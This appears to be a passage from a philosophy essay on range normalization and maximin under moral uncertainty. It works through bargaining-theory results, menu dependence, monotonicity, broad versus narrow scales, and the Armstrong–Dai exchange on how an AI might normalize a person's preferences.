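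Jason could avoid the loss by choosing a plan for the whole series at the start. Keeping A and paying nothing is better on every view than paying three times to get A back. But he would have to stick to the plan when the offers came, even though applying leximin to each offer alone would lead him to accept.

### What Appendix C proves

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove in Appendix C of their article that narrow normalization can produce cycles when an agent maximizes expected value. Their example has three theories, R, S and T, and three options, here called X, Y and Z:

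| Option | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow statistical method uses only which one each theory prefers. It must treat the theories alike, so it gives every theory the same gap between the two options, whether it equalizes the range, the variance or some other statistic. Maximizing expected value then means choosing the option preferred by theories with more total credence. The pairwise choices among X, Y and Z form a cycle, because Y beats X with 0.7 of the credence, Z beats Y with 0.7, and X beats Z with 0.6.

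The result is that at least one agent, with fixed credences in fixed theories, gets a cycle from every narrow statistical method if she maximizes expected value. Not every such agent will face one. If this agent had 60% credence in R, she would follow R on every pair and prefer Z to Y to X.

The proof doesn't cover maximin either. The three theories disagree about every pair, so maximin ranks the two options in each pair equally and there is no cycle. That isn't much of an advantage, since maximin avoids inconsistency only by failing to decide between the options. Leximin produces the same cycle as the proof, whatever the agent's credences are. The agent with 60% credence in R therefore has consistent preferences if she maximizes expected value but not if she uses leximin.

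Maximizing expected value also violates contraction independence in this example. When all three options are available and the range is the unit, the expected scores of X, Y and Z are 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The agent chooses Z from the full menu, but X when only X and Z remain.

Sepielli had made a similar objection, but only to Lockhart's principle. Appendix C extends it to every narrow statistical method. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord treat the cycles as a reason to reject narrow normalization, "though not necessarily a decisive reason".

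### Defending menu dependence

One defense is that the best attainable value determines how much a choice gives up under each hypothesis. An option that scores 0.5 under hypothesis 2 gives up half of that hypothesis's range, so picking the option with the highest minimum score is the same as picking the one whose largest proportional loss is smallest. Without E, choosing B gives up 40 of the 80 units in hypothesis 2's range. With E, it gives up 120 of 160, so an agent who judges options by what she gives up has to consider E even if she doesn't choose it.

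Kalai and Smorodinsky had a related complaint about Nash's solution. As Rachmilevitch explains, player 2 can end up with less after the feasible set expands, even if the expansion lets player 2 get more at every payoff for player 1. Suppose an agent can use lotteries over three options that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) under two hypotheses. Nash's rule chooses the third. If she gains an option scoring (1, 0.7), Nash's rule switches to it, and the score under hypothesis 2 falls from 0.75 to 0.7. Maximin chooses a lottery that scores about 0.77 under both. A bargainer who received the hypothesis 2 scores as payoffs might reasonably complain about Nash's rule. It is harder to see what is wrong with the rule for a single agent choosing between hypotheses, since the switch loses her 0.05 under one and gains her 0.25 under the other.

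Bargaining power provides another reason to reject contraction independence. In a companion to the paper on responsibility for skills, Nakamura (2025) explains that the axiom requires the same choice even when shrinking the feasible set has greatly changed the balance of power between the players. Nakamura therefore requires independence only when everyone has the same maximum both before and after the change. Removing E lowers the maximum under hypothesis 2 but not under hypothesis 1, so the weaker axiom permits the switch from C to B. But value hypotheses have no bargaining power, so the agent can't justify the switch this way.

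Changing the normalization method won't solve the problem. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that no normalization is independent of irrelevant alternatives if it respects the Pareto principle and doesn't let one hypothesis dictate the choice. Nash's rule chose B with or without E, but it is independent of irrelevant alternatives only if its zero is fixed. If the agent sets the zero at the worst available values, removing A lowers B's gain under hypothesis 2 from 40 to 0, and the rule switches from B to C.

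Maskin (2022) makes a parallel argument about elections. He criticizes Arrow's condition, which shares a name with Nash's axiom but concerns changes in voters' rankings rather than in the menu. The condition is attractive because it rules out spoilers. A candidate is a spoiler if B beats C when every voter ranks that candidate low, but loses to C when some voters rank the candidate high. But a voting rule that satisfies the condition can't respond to how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition that still addresses vote-splitting.

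E fits his description of a spoiler. B beats C if E's value under hypothesis 2 is below 120, and C beats B if it is above 120. A spoiler in an election changes the winner by taking votes from another candidate. E only changes the scale, so the usual complaint about spoilers doesn't apply.

These defenses show that an agent without a common scale has to look beyond B and C to judge how much the gap between them matters, but not that she should look only at the options she can choose now. She knew before E became available that hypothesis 2 assigns it a value of 180, so she learns nothing about hypothesis 2 when E becomes available. Availability matters only if passing up an available option is worse than failing to get one that was never available.

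Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord note that, on many moral views, an option's choice-worthiness depends on the available alternatives. For example, saving one child might be admirable if the only alternative is saving nobody, but wrong if the agent could save two for the same sacrifice. The values such a theory assigns already reflect which options are available. But in the running example, B and C keep their values when E is added, so the reversal comes entirely from the normalization.

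### Who controls the menu?

If unchosen options affect the result, whoever decides which options the agent sees can steer her choice. An adviser who wants her to choose C can add E or leave out A. An adviser who prefers B can leave out E, or both D and E.

The adviser might even get away with inventing E. An agent who believes E is available will choose C, so she never tries E and may never learn that it doesn't exist. Inventing an option she would choose is riskier, because she would discover the lie when she tried to take that option.

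An adviser can also steer the choice by adding a near-duplicate of an option, though not an exact duplicate. Suppose A and D are the only options, so they tie with a lowest score of 0. If the adviser adds a variant of A worth 9.9 and 21, it scores 0.99 and 0.0125. Its lowest score is above 0, so the agent chooses it, and the result is nearly the best possible under hypothesis 1. If the adviser instead adds a variant of D worth 0.1 and 99, it scores 0.01 and 0.9875, and the agent's choice is nearly the best possible under hypothesis 2. Allowing lotteries nearly eliminates this effect. Without the variants, the agent tosses a fair coin between A and D, and adding either variant shifts this split by less than one percentage point.

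Maximin never selects an option if another one on the menu is better under every hypothesis, so an adviser can't make the agent accept the worse option by adding decoys. Leaving options out is more dangerous, because the adviser can hide the better one.

The agent could try to protect herself by listing the options on her own, but this may be impractical. A reader of *Intertheoretic utility comparison* commented that methods which list every possible action or policy are often intractable, or else open to "adversarial enumeration". Range normalization is especially vulnerable to a selective list, because adding or omitting one option at one end of a hypothesis's range can change that hypothesis's scores for all the other options except any at the opposite end.

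## How do the verdicts move when the agent can do more?

A menu can also grow without an adviser, such as when the agent earns more money or gains authority over other people. Her value hypotheses and the values they give her old options stay the same. But if a new option is the best or worst available under some hypothesis, the normalized scores under that hypothesis change.

### Moving each end of the range

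The normalized score is (u − worst)/(best − worst). A higher best value increases only the denominator, so every existing option's score shrinks in the same proportion. This is why adding E, worth 0 and 180, halved the other options' scores under hypothesis 2.

For the worst value, it is easier to look at how far an option falls short of a perfect score:

**1 − score = (best − u) / (best − worst)**

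If the worst value falls, every shortfall shrinks in the same proportion, so scores rise. Suppose the agent gains F instead of E, and F is worth 0 under hypothesis 1 and −140 under hypothesis 2. F triples the range under hypothesis 2 from 80 to 240, which cuts every shortfall to a third of its size. A's score rises from 0 to 2/3, and B's from 1/2 to 5/6.

Maximin favors whichever hypothesis has the lowest score. It therefore favors a hypothesis more when that hypothesis's best value rises, because this lowers its scores for existing options, and less when its worst value falls, because this raises them.

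The agent's best lottery over the original menu scores 17/31 under both hypotheses and is worth 5.48 under hypothesis 1 and 63.9 under hypothesis 2. Once E is available, the same lottery scores only 17/62 under hypothesis 2, so she moves toward options that rank higher under that hypothesis. Her best lottery is now an even mix of A and E, which scores ½ under both hypotheses. Including B, C or D can't improve on this, because the two scores of any mix of A and E add up to 1, while B's add up to only 0.85 and those of C and D to less.

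With F instead of E, the original lottery scores about 0.85 under hypothesis 2, so she moves toward options that hypothesis 1 ranks higher. If she chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, the scores are 0.6 + 0.4p and 5/6 − p/6. They are equal at p = 7/17, where both are 13/17, or about 0.765.

| Menu | Best lottery | Value under hypothesis 1 | Value under hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | B with 23/31, C with 8/31 | 5.48 | 63.9 |
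| A to D and E | A with 1/2, E with 1/2 | 5 | 100 |
| A to D and F | A with 7/17, B with 10/17 | 7.65 | 43.5 |
| A to D, E and F | A with 2/3, E with 1/3 | 6.67 | 73.3 |

None of these lotteries includes F. The agent has no reason to choose it, since no other option is worse under either hypothesis. Yet gaining the ability to do F makes the result about 20 units worse under hypothesis 2, only because she could now do something terrible by that hypothesis's standards.

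An agent that gains the power to help many people often gains the power to harm many people too. In the last row of the table, the agent gains E and F together, and both hypotheses score higher than they did with the original menu. F still lowers hypothesis 2's score, which would be 100 if the agent had gained only E.

The two effects differ in how large they can get. Raising the best value under hypothesis 2 can never push the score under hypothesis 1 below ½, because the agent can always toss a coin between the best options under the two hypotheses. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* describes a general version of this coin toss, the random dictator policy, which picks a hypothesis at random and does whatever is best under it. With n equally likely hypotheses, the policy scores at least 1/n under each, so the maximin lottery does too. If E were worth 1,020 under hypothesis 2 instead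 of 180, the agent would still toss a coin between A and E. The expected value would still be 5 under hypothesis 1, and it would be 520 under hypothesis 2.

Lowering the worst value can do more damage. The agent's choice still scores at least halfway up hypothesis 2's range, but that range now extends down to F, so the halfway point may be a very bad outcome. If F were worth −1,400, the agent would choose A with probability 7/8 and B otherwise, which is worth 9.5 under hypothesis 1 and 25 under hypothesis 2. The lower F's value, the closer she comes to choosing A with certainty, even though A was the worst of the original options under hypothesis 2.

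### What individual monotonicity guarantees

Kalai and Smorodinsky wanted a bargainer to benefit, or at least not lose, when his opportunities improve, and they called their axiom individual monotonicity. As Rachmilevitch states it, the axiom compares two bargaining problems with the same disagreement point and the same best value for player 1. If the most player 2 can get, for each amount player 1 might get, is at least as high in the second problem as in the first, then the solution must give player 2 at least as much in the second problem.

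For an agent with two hypotheses, the disagreement point is the pair of worst values. So if new options leave both worst values and the best value under hypothesis 1 unchanged, the value under hypothesis 2 must not fall. E meets these conditions, and this value rises from 63.9 to 100.

This guarantee always holds for maximin with lotteries. Suppose instead that the agent gained some options under these conditions and the value under hypothesis 2 fell. The score under hypothesis 2 would also fall, because the range under that hypothesis can't have shrunk. The best lottery gives both hypotheses the same score, so the score under hypothesis 1 would fall too, and the value would fall with it, since the range under hypothesis 1 hasn't changed. But the old lottery is still available and would be better under both hypotheses, so the agent wouldn't have given it up.

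Kalai and Smorodinsky's theorem is that only their solution satisfies this axiom together with Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence of the parties' units and zeros. Kıbrıs gives a short proof. Applied to the running example, it starts with a smaller menu containing only A, D and an option M that scores 17/31 under both hypotheses. With free disposal, this problem is symmetric between the hypotheses, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require M. B and C then replace M, and the agent can mix them to get the same scores. Every old outcome is still feasible and neither hypothesis's best value has changed, so the axiom doesn't allow either hypothesis's score to fall. No other feasible pair of scores is at least as good for both, so the solution must stay at 17/31 each. This step uses the axiom only when both best values stay fixed. Kıbrıs credits Roth with noticing that a weaker condition,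 restricted monotonicity, is therefore enough for the theorem.

The guarantee doesn't cover hypothesis 1 when the agent gains E, because it requires hypothesis 2's best value to stay at 100 and E raises it to 180. The argument above also fails for hypothesis 1. The value under hypothesis 1 falls from 5.48 to 5, and the score falls from 0.548 to 0.5. The score under hypothesis 2 falls by the same amount, but the value rises because each point of score is now worth twice as many units. The old lottery is therefore better than the new one under hypothesis 1 but worse under hypothesis 2.

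Adding an option that raises the best value under hypothesis 2 doesn't always lower the expected value of the agent's choice under hypothesis 1. If E were worth 8 under hypothesis 1 instead of 0, the agent would choose E with probability 5/6 and A otherwise. That lottery is worth 8.33 under hypothesis 1 and 153.3 under hypothesis 2, so adding E would raise the expected value under both. Adding the original E lowers it under hypothesis 1 because E is as bad as D under hypothesis 1 and changes the scale under hypothesis 2.

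Strong monotonicity would rule out such losses, since it requires that no party lose when the feasible set grows and the disagreement point stays the same. Kıbrıs notes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates it because that solution depends on the parties' best values. The egalitarian rule, which gives every party the same gain in raw units, satisfies it. When the agent gains E, the equal gain rises from 9.1 units to 9.4, so both hypotheses benefit.

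But the egalitarian rule needs a common unit, which the agent doesn't have. In one version of Kıbrıs's European Union example, doubling the numbers that represent the Union's preferences moves the egalitarian tariff from half to two-thirds of the highest possible rate, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff stays at half.

The egalitarian rule also gives up the guarantee of at least half the range under each hypothesis. A gain of 9.4 is 94% of the range under hypothesis 1 but only 6% under hypothesis 2. *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017) describes the same trade-off for people dividing a cake into connected pieces. If the rule equalizes the fraction of the cake's total value that each person receives, each of n people gets at least 1/n by her own standards, but someone may lose when the cake grows. If it equalizes absolute values, nobody loses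 when the cake grows, but someone may get less than 1/n.

Maximin keeps even the weaker guarantee only if the agent can use lotteries. If she must choose a single option and gains one worth 5.5 and 64, which scores 0.55 under both hypotheses, she switches to it from B, whose lowest score is 0.5. The value under hypothesis 1 then falls from 6 to 5.5, even though neither hypothesis's range has changed. If she could use lotteries, she would also choose the new option, but it would replace a lottery worth 5.48 and 63.9, so the value would rise slightly under both hypotheses. With three or more hypotheses, a similar problem arises even when lotteries are allowed, which is why Imai had to weaken the monotonicity condition for leximin.

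None of these axioms protects hypothesis 2 from F, because F changes the disagreement point. *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) finds that the best-known solutions increase a party's payoff when its disagreement value rises and the feasible set stays the same. By the same logic, a party's payoff should fall when its disagreement value falls.

That makes sense for a bargainer with a fallback, but F isn't what happens if bargaining fails. An agent who favors hypothesis 1 after gaining F in effect counts avoiding F as a gain under hypothesis 2. It is hard to see why she should, since she had no reason to choose F under either hypothesis. The effect of E is easier to defend because E is a real opportunity, and under hypothesis 2 the agent gives up much more by declining it than she used to give up by declining D.

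### What happens if she adds the scores

Relative utilitarianism responds differently to E. It ranks options by a sum, and the ranking doesn't depend on where each hypothesis's zero is, so only the size of the range matters. Whether the best value rose or the worst value fell, a wider range shrinks the normalized gap between any two existing options, so the hypothesis has less weight in choices among them.

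| Menu | Units of hypothesis 2 that offset one unit of hypothesis 1 | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| A to D | 8 | B |
| A to D and E | 16 | A and E, tied |
| A to D and F | 24 | A |
| A to D, E and F | 32 | A |

Moving from B to A gains 4 units under hypothesis 1 and loses 40 under hypothesis 2, so A beats B when the exchange rate is above 10. E and F both raise the rate above that level, so gaining E moves this agent toward hypothesis 1's favorite among the original options. Maximin without lotteries switches in the opposite direction, from B to C.

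E ties with A because its full score of 1 under hypothesis 2 makes up for some of the lost weight. If the agent breaks the tie by choosing A, she gets 20 under hypothesis 2, its worst value, even though her opportunities under that hypothesis have improved. Individual monotonicity rules this out. F offers no such compensation, so both rules move toward hypothesis 1 when the agent gains F.

Armstrong noted a related effect in a comment on his post about his own method, which also adds rescaled utilities. If he rescales separately for each possible size of the universe, total utilitarianism gets less weight in large universes.

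### Dividing a growing resource

So far, the agent's abilities have grown one option at a time. Often they grow more smoothly, as when she has more money to divide. Suppose she has R units of a resource and two hypotheses about how to use it. On the first, every unit spent on its aims adds the same amount of value. Total utilitarianism might be like this if each additional happy life takes the same amount of the resource to create. On the second, units add value only until she has spent K of them on its aims. A view on which she only has to provide for her family might be like this.

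Let x be the amount she spends on the linear hypothesis. Each hypothesis is at its worst when it gets nothing. If R is at least K, the linear hypothesis has a best value of R and the satiable one has a best value of K. Maximin makes the two scores equal:

**x / R = (R − x) / K**

Solving for x gives R²/(K + R), so the linear hypothesis receives a share R/(K + R) of the resource. Both hypotheses also score R/(K + R). When R is less than K, the satiable hypothesis behaves like a linear one and each gets half the resource.

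| Resource | Linear hypothesis gets | Satiable hypothesis gets | Score of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.5K | 0.5K | 50% |
| 3K | 2.25K | 0.75K | 75% |
| 9K | 8.1K | 0.9K | 90% |
| 99K | 98.01K | 0.99K | 99% |

As the resource grows, the share that goes to the linear hypothesis rises from half to 99% in the table. The satiable hypothesis also gets more units in every row and comes closer to full satisfaction, so the split would look unfair only if the agent cared about equal shares of the resource. The conflict between the two hypotheses nearly disappears, because satisfying the satiable one uses so little of the resource.

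Maximizing the sum of the scores instead of the minimum gives a similar division. Once R exceeds K, a unit adds 1/K to the sum if it goes to the satiable hypothesis and only 1/R if it goes to the linear one. She therefore gives the satiable hypothesis the K units it can use and the linear one the rest. With 9K units, the linear hypothesis gets 8K, compared with 8.1K under maximin.

The table assumes that the worst she can do under the linear hypothesis is to spend nothing on it. Suppose she could also use each unit to do as much harm, by that hypothesis's standards, as she could do good. Its range would then run from −R to R, and maximin would give it less of the resource. With K units, its share would fall from half to a third. With 9K units, it would get about 8.05K instead of 8.1K, so the ability to do harm matters much less when she has plenty.

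Neither hypothesis loses anything in this example as the resource grows. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) proves a general result of this kind. When two parties divide a single good by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, neither loses if there is more of it. The result fails for two or more goods.

An example with land and water shows how it fails. Suppose the agent has 12 acres but only enough water to farm 6. Each acre she keeps as a nature reserve has value under one hypothesis, and each acre she farms has value under the other. She makes 8 acres a reserve and farms the other 4, which achieves two-thirds of the best possible value under each hypothesis. Then she finds a well that would let her farm all 12 acres. This doubles the best possible value under the second hypothesis, so she now gives each use 6 acres. The reserve shrinks by 2 acres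 because of a well she never uses, since she already had enough water to farm 6 acres.

A bargainer who wanted the reserve would have a reason to hide the well. But an agent with these hypotheses who is nearly certain that the first is right should regret finding the well, even though it took nothing away from her and she can leave it alone. Under plain maximin, she cannot act on that near certainty.

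### Would a more capable person have different values?

Armstrong's *Synthesising divergent preferences* describes how an AI might combine a person's conflicting preferences into one utility function. His example is someone who is vaguely attracted to total utilitarianism, has some egalitarian preferences, and has many judgments about particular cases from history and fiction. The AI rescales each preference by its range, from the worst policy for that preference to the best, then weights each one by its strength and adds them up.

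This is a weighted sum, not maximin. A reader warned that an error in one of many components could dominate the sum. Armstrong agreed and said he thought a "soft min" would be better for this problem. A soft min gives the lowest scores extra weight without ignoring the rest. With either method, the AI needs to know each component's range.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether the best policy meant the best a human could realistically do or the best without human limits. Armstrong first replied that either would work. Dai pointed out that the two would give very different scales. With no limits on his abilities, someone following total hedonic utilitarianism, which values only the total balance of pleasure over pain, would take over the universe and fill it with pleasure. An ordinary person might control one eight-billionth of it, so the two ranges would differ by a factor of eight billion.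 If a utility function has steeply diminishing returns, taking over the universe would add much less, and the factor might be only 2 or 100.

If the normalized utilities are summed, moving from ordinary to unlimited abilities would make each unit of total utilitarian value count 80 million to 4 billion times less relative to a unit of the other utility. The effect under maximin is harder to predict because both ends of the range move. An agent who could fill the universe with pleasure could also fill it with suffering, and on that scale nearly everything an ordinary person could do would score about the same.

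Armstrong then corrected himself and said the range should cover the best and the worst that the person herself could do. Dai objected that the AI would then infer different values from two people who were identical except that one was more capable. He found this especially strange in the context of AI. He also asked whether the AI should use the abilities of the person herself, a typical human or the most capable human alive.

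The running example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose three people have the same two hypotheses and differ only in what they can do. An AI sets its scales according to one person's abilities, then has to choose a lottery over A, B, C and D.

| What the person can do | Lottery the AI chooses | Value under hypothesis 1 | Value under hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | B with 74%, C with 26% | 5.48 | 63.9 |
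| A to D and E | C with 90%, D with 10% | 3.60 | 77.5 |
| A to D and F | A with 41%, B with 59% | 7.65 | 43.5 |

The AI has the same options in every row, and the three people would give those options the same values under each hypothesis. It still acts differently for each person because of things it can't do itself.

Armstrong replied that the range is supposed to measure how much it matters, according to a utility function, whether the person works for it or against it, including the full impact of her choice. If she is about to program an AI, that impact could be enormous, so the range is enormous too. He suggested picturing the AI as deciding whether to maximize the utility function, and setting the gap between yes and no equal for every function.

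The reply explains why a person's range can extend far beyond what she could do with her own hands, but it doesn't by itself answer Dai's objection. If two people have identical values and only one is about to program an AI, counting the full impact makes the difference between their ranges larger.

The yes-or-no picture gives Armstrong a better answer. If the same AI asks the question on behalf of both people, the gap depends on what the AI could do, so the gap is the same for both. The AI would then infer the same scales from each of them. Those scales would still depend on how powerful the AI is, but that is less strange, because the AI is now making the decision and range normalization has always used the decision-maker's own options.

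Whether the remaining dependence is acceptable is partly a question of whether we have true values, and Dai and Armstrong disagreed about that. Dai thought we might eventually work out what our true values are, in which case normalization might not be needed. Until then, he preferred to keep options open instead of committing to a particular process, though he allowed that this one might be a second-best choice under time pressure. Armstrong was "entirely convinced" that there are no such true values. He thought that different assumptions give different values for the same person, and that we can choose between the assumptions only by appealing to our own contradictory preferences about them.

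Someone who agrees with Dai can still use range normalization as a temporary way to make decisions, but she shouldn't treat the scales as a discovery about what anyone values, because a person doesn't learn how much pleasure matters compared with equality by becoming more powerful.

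## Over which options should the range be taken?

So far the agent has scaled her hypotheses by whatever she can do at the moment. This is why the scales shift when E or F appears, and why two people with the same hypotheses can end up with different scales. She could make the scales steadier by measuring each hypothesis's range over a wider set of options. There are at least five candidates:

- the present menu, as in Lockhart's principle
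- every policy open to the agent, as in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*
- every conceivable option, which Sepielli suggested
- the menus she might face, averaging their ranges by prior probability, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose
- the plans available at one fixed date, which Gustafsson considers and rejects

Taking the range over only the options in the present menu gives a narrow method, which rescales within each decision. A broad method uses one scale across many decisions.

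### Decisions with different stakes

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer a broad scale partly because narrow scales can produce cycles on small menus. Their more important reason is that a narrow scale can't show that a decision matters more on one hypothesis than on another. As we saw earlier, this can lead to a worse result under both hypotheses over two opposed decisions. Suppose, in a similar pair, that Monday's choice is between an option worth 10 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, and an option worth 0 under hypothesis 1 and 1 under hypothesis 2. Tuesday's choice is the same, except that the 10 and the 1 are swapped. An agent who rescales each day separately tosses a coin each day, for a total expected value of 5.5 under each hypothesis.

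If she rescales over policies instead, she compares four plans for the two days. Each hypothesis's range now runs from 0 to 11.

| Monday | Tuesday | Value under hypothesis 1 | Value under hypothesis 2 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow 1 | Follow 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow 1 | Follow 2 | 10 | 10 | **0.91** |
| Follow 2 | Follow 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Follow 2 | Follow 2 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

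Maximin picks the plan worth 10 under each hypothesis, almost twice as much as the coin tosses.

The improvement comes from choosing a whole policy, and the wider scale alone would not have produced it. Suppose she uses the common scale but still applies maximin to each day separately, with that day's worst option as zero. On Monday she then follows hypothesis 1 with probability only 1/11, because that makes the expected gain 10/11 under both hypotheses. On Tuesday she follows hypothesis 2 with probability 1/11 for the same reason. The two days together are worth about 1.8 under each hypothesis, much less than the 5.5 she gets from narrow scales.

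An agent with equal credences who adds scores doesn't have this problem. Once both hypotheses share a scale, 10 outweighs 1 on each day, and she arrives at the best plan without comparing plans. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord have this kind of agent in mind, so their case for broad scales doesn't carry over to maximin unless the agent also evaluates whole policies.

Even when the range is taken over policies, maximin sometimes follows the hypothesis with less at stake. Suppose the agent will face one decision, which has a 90% chance of being like Monday's and a 10% chance of being like Tuesday's. If she always followed the hypothesis with more at stake, her policy would score 0.99 under hypothesis 1 but only 0.53 under hypothesis 2. Under the maximin policy, she follows hypothesis 2 with a probability of about 32% if the decision is like Monday's, and both scores are 0.68. If she follows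 hypothesis 2 in that case, she gives up 10 units under hypothesis 1 to gain 1 unit under hypothesis 2. The policy still scores higher under both hypotheses than tossing a coin, which scores 0.5 under each.

### Averaging over possible menus

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would have the agent calculate each theory's range on every menu she might face and average these ranges, weighting each by its menu's probability. In the 90% example, the average range is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 under hypothesis 1 and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 under hypothesis 2.

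These are also the ranges over policies. Under a given hypothesis, the best policy takes the best option on every menu and the worst policy takes the worst, so the gap between them is the average of the menus' ranges. The two proposals therefore give the same unit as long as they use the same probabilities and the agent's choices don't affect which menus she faces.

The average range depends on which probabilities are used. If the agent uses her current credences, the scale changes as she learns what decisions lie ahead. Suppose she first thinks Monday-type and Tuesday-type decisions are equally likely, so both hypotheses have an average range of 5.5. She then learns that the chance of a Monday-type decision is 90%. One unit under hypothesis 2 now counts as much as 4.8 units under hypothesis 1, though she has learned nothing about either hypothesis. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord warn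 that an agent with a shifting scale may be required to choose an option knowing that, once she has chosen it, she will wish she had chosen another.

They therefore use her fundamental prior. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on the priors she had in the past. He also cites Pivato's complaint that they never justify this measure and add it only because their theory needs it. Pivato is criticizing variance normalization, but his complaint also applies to averaged ranges, so an agent who averages across menus loses part of the advantage that ranges had over variance.

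Broad scales are also harder to use. An agent can apply a narrow scale by comparing the options on the menu, but to apply a broad one she has to know roughly where each option falls among all those she might ever face. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that she often won't know this. They reply that their theory is a "criterion of rightness", an account of what makes a choice correct, and that the rules people should try to follow are a separate question. That is a fair answer for a theory of right choice, but it doesn't help someone who turned to range normalization because she had to decide and had no other scale.

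### Every conceivable option

Measuring the range over every conceivable option would avoid the priors and the dependence on what the agent can do. But total utilitarianism has no best conceivable option. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also see a problem for views on which an option's value depends on its alternatives, since the same act may have a different value in each set of options that includes it.

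Maximin has a further problem even when every hypothesis has bounds. Suppose the values of conceivable options run from −1,000 to 1,000 under hypothesis 1 and from 0 to 10,000 under hypothesis 2. The original menu then occupies a tiny part of each range:

| Option | Score under hypothesis 1 | Score under hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.505 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.503 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.502 | 0.0075 |
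| D | 0.500 | 0.010 |

Each option's lowest score comes from hypothesis 2, so maximin picks D, just as it would if the agent were certain of hypothesis 2. If the range under hypothesis 2 ran from −10,000 to 200 instead, every option would score above 0.98 under that hypothesis. The lowest scores would then all come from hypothesis 1, and maximin would pick A.

The same thing can happen whenever a scale covers a much wider range than the options in the decision. Choosing among those options barely changes the normalized scores, so the hypothesis that places ordinary life lower on its scale determines the choice. The other hypothesis can then have no influence, which was also the problem with raw maximin. Among the broad methods, ranges over the agent's own policies seem to fit maximin best, provided that she also chooses among those policies.

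### Gustafsson's argument about sequences

Gustafsson's case of the agent about to read a new argument shows what can go wrong if she doesn't. As before, the risky option is worth 5 on the theory the argument favors and 1 on the other, and the safe option is worth 4 on both.

If lotteries are allowed, maximin on a narrow scale requires a coin toss between the two options. If theory 1 is true, the argument has a 60% chance of supporting it, in which case the toss is worth 4.5. Otherwise it is worth 2.5. The expected value is 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 3.7, and it is the same if theory 2 is true. Always playing safe is worth 4 on both theories, so maximin with narrow scales requires a plan that is worse on both.

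An agent who adds scores runs into trouble because she follows her shifting credences. Maximin ignores credences, so an agent who uses it tosses the coin even if the argument leaves her credences at 50%. The plan is then worth only 3.5 on each theory.

Rescaling over plans fixes this. The best plan for theory 1 is to take the risk only if the argument favors theory 1, which is worth 4.6 on theory 1 and 2.8 on theory 2. The best plan for theory 2 has these values reversed. Each theory's range runs from 2.8 to 4.6, so always playing safe scores 1.2/1.8, or two-thirds, on both. Tossing a coin between the two theories' best plans scores only one-half on both, so playing safe is the maximin choice.

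Gustafsson objects that this solution privileges the moment at which the agent makes her plan. It violates what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the right choice in a situation doesn't depend on options the agent can no longer reach. If the argument turns out to favor theory 1, the agent still plays safe, partly because of a choice she would have faced had it favored theory 2. Gustafsson doubts that this choice should matter, since she can no longer reach it.

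He also argues that no approach can both satisfy Decision-Tree Separability and avoid dominated plans (plans that are worse than another on every theory) unless it compares value between theories. We can extend his argument to lotteries. If the agent takes the risky option with probability r whichever theory the argument favors, her plan is worth 4 − 0.6r on both theories, so any chance of taking the risk makes it worse than playing safe. But if she can't compare the theories' stakes and looks only at the decision in front of her, she has no reason to rule out the option that the more credible theory prefers.

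An agent who uses range-normalized maximin has less reason than most to keep Decision-Tree Separability. She already lets options she will never choose set her scale, and letting options she can no longer reach set it is not very different. Gustafsson also objects that an agent who sticks to an early plan ignores new moral evidence, but such evidence makes no difference under plain maximin anyway unless it eliminates a hypothesis. The agent does need to be able to carry out her plan when the time comes.

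### A scale fixed at one date

The agent could instead set her scale once and keep it when new options are added. Suppose she sets it while only A, B, C and D are available, so that hypothesis 1 runs from 0 to 10 and hypothesis 2 from 20 to 100. When E becomes available, it scores 0 under hypothesis 1 and 160/80 = 2 under hypothesis 2, so scores can now exceed 1.

If she chooses A with probability p and E otherwise, the scores are p under hypothesis 1 and 2(1 − p) under hypothesis 2. They are equal at p = 2/3, and adding B, C or D doesn't help. This lottery is worth 6.67 under hypothesis 1 and 73.3 under hypothesis 2, up from 5.48 and 63.9 before E was available. If she had rescaled to include E, the value under hypothesis 1 would have fallen to 5.

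This is an instance of the proportional solution from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), which makes the parties' gains over the disagreement point as large as possible while keeping them in a fixed ratio. Here each unit gained under hypothesis 1 corresponds to eight units under hypothesis 2, because the original ranges were 10 and 80. Saglam calls such solutions exogenously proportional, since the ratio comes from outside the bargaining problem.

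On the fixed scale, new options don't change the old lottery's scores. It still scores 17/31 under both hypotheses, and maximin replaces it only with something whose lower score is higher, so new options can't make the outcome worse under either hypothesis. F, which is worth −140 under hypothesis 2, scores −2 on this scale and no longer affects the choice. If the agent can't use lotteries, she still chooses B whether or not E is available.

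The guarantee is slightly weaker for maximin than for Kalai's solution. Suppose the agent has A to D and gains an option worth 12 under hypothesis 1 and 260 under hypothesis 2, which scores 1.2 and 3. She takes it. If she then gains an option worth 15 and 140, which scores 1.5 under both, she switches, and the value under hypothesis 2 falls from 260 to 140. Kalai's solution avoids this fall because it would have discarded hypothesis 2's surplus above a score of 1.2 at the earlier step, but an agent choosing between hypotheses has no reason to do that.

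Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extend proportional solutions to games in which players can form coalitions. They prove that these are the only monotonic solutions that satisfy some other weak axioms. So an agent who wants protection from losses when her options grow has few alternatives to fixed proportions.

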